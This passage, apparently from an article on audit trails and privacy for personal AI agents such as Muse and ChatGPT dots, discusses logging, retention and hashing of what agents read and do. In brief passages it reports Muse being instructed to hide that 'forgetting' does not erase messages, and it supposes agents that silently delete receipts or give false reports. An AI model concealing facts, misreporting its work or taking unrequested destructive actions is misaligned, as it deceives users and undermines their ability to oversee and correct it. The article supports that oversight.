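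Columbus advises security teams that can't see inside Muse to check which keys a business service has issued and read that service's audit trail. This shows what reached the service, but not the permission or the email that led to it. The audit trail is more useful if the agent has its own credential, as Cowork does for each session, because the company can then tell the agent's actions from the employee's.

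OpenAI gave administrators a view of agents' activity in May 2026, but its release notes describe it as a feature for workspace agents, which teams build and share, rather than for personal dots. This matters more now that dots are available by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, as *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* confirmed on 2 December. A company that hasn't opted out should check what it can see of its employees' dots before it needs to investigate one.

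### A record of other people's lives

At 500 actions a week, the teacher's audit trail would grow by 26,000 entries a year. Together, the entries would show when she sleeps, whom she writes to, what she buys and where she travels. A thief, an employer or a controlling partner could learn more from this record than from most of the accounts it covers.

The record also covers people who never chose to use the agent or share information with it, such as a friend who emails the user. TIME's analysis of Muse's internal instructions found that every hour the agent updates files on its user and on people mentioned in the chats, messages and emails it has read. The files can include how two people met, their disputes, and "tensions and alliances" in their social group. A Meta spokesperson didn't dispute the findings and said that Muse remembers information about others that users choose to share.

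These files are part of Muse's memory, which has a different purpose from an audit trail. An audit trail that copied everything the agent had read would duplicate them, and the copies could survive after the user deleted the originals. Users already have trouble telling what has been deleted. TIME reports that asking Muse to forget something doesn't necessarily erase the message that contained it, and that Muse is instructed not to mention this. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* raises a similar concern about agents in general, that they will create new data about people and store it where those people can't reach it.

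Developers can reduce the privacy risk by recording an email's message number and fingerprint instead of its text. The teacher can still open the email in her mailbox and use the fingerprint to check whether the text has changed. If she deletes the email, though, she loses the evidence of what the agent read. The software could keep an encrypted copy of the text for a few weeks, in case she needs to investigate an attack, and then destroy the key. The hash chain would still work because it needs only the fingerprint.

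Some entries can also be kept longer than others. Microsoft (2025) gives the example of a business that keeps records of routine data imports for 90 days and of financial operations for up to a year. For a personal agent, the period should depend on how long the user might take to notice a mistake. A log that goes back only 30 days would do little to help a user who discovers in April that her agent has been deleting receipts since January.

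A full record of the agent's actions seems worth keeping, because without it the teacher can't tell a false report from a true one. A full copy of everything the agent reads is much harder to justify. The father who asked for Thursday at 4 pm might have explained that his daughter had a hospital appointment on Tuesday, and the teacher can check the agent's reply without storing a second copy of that explanation.
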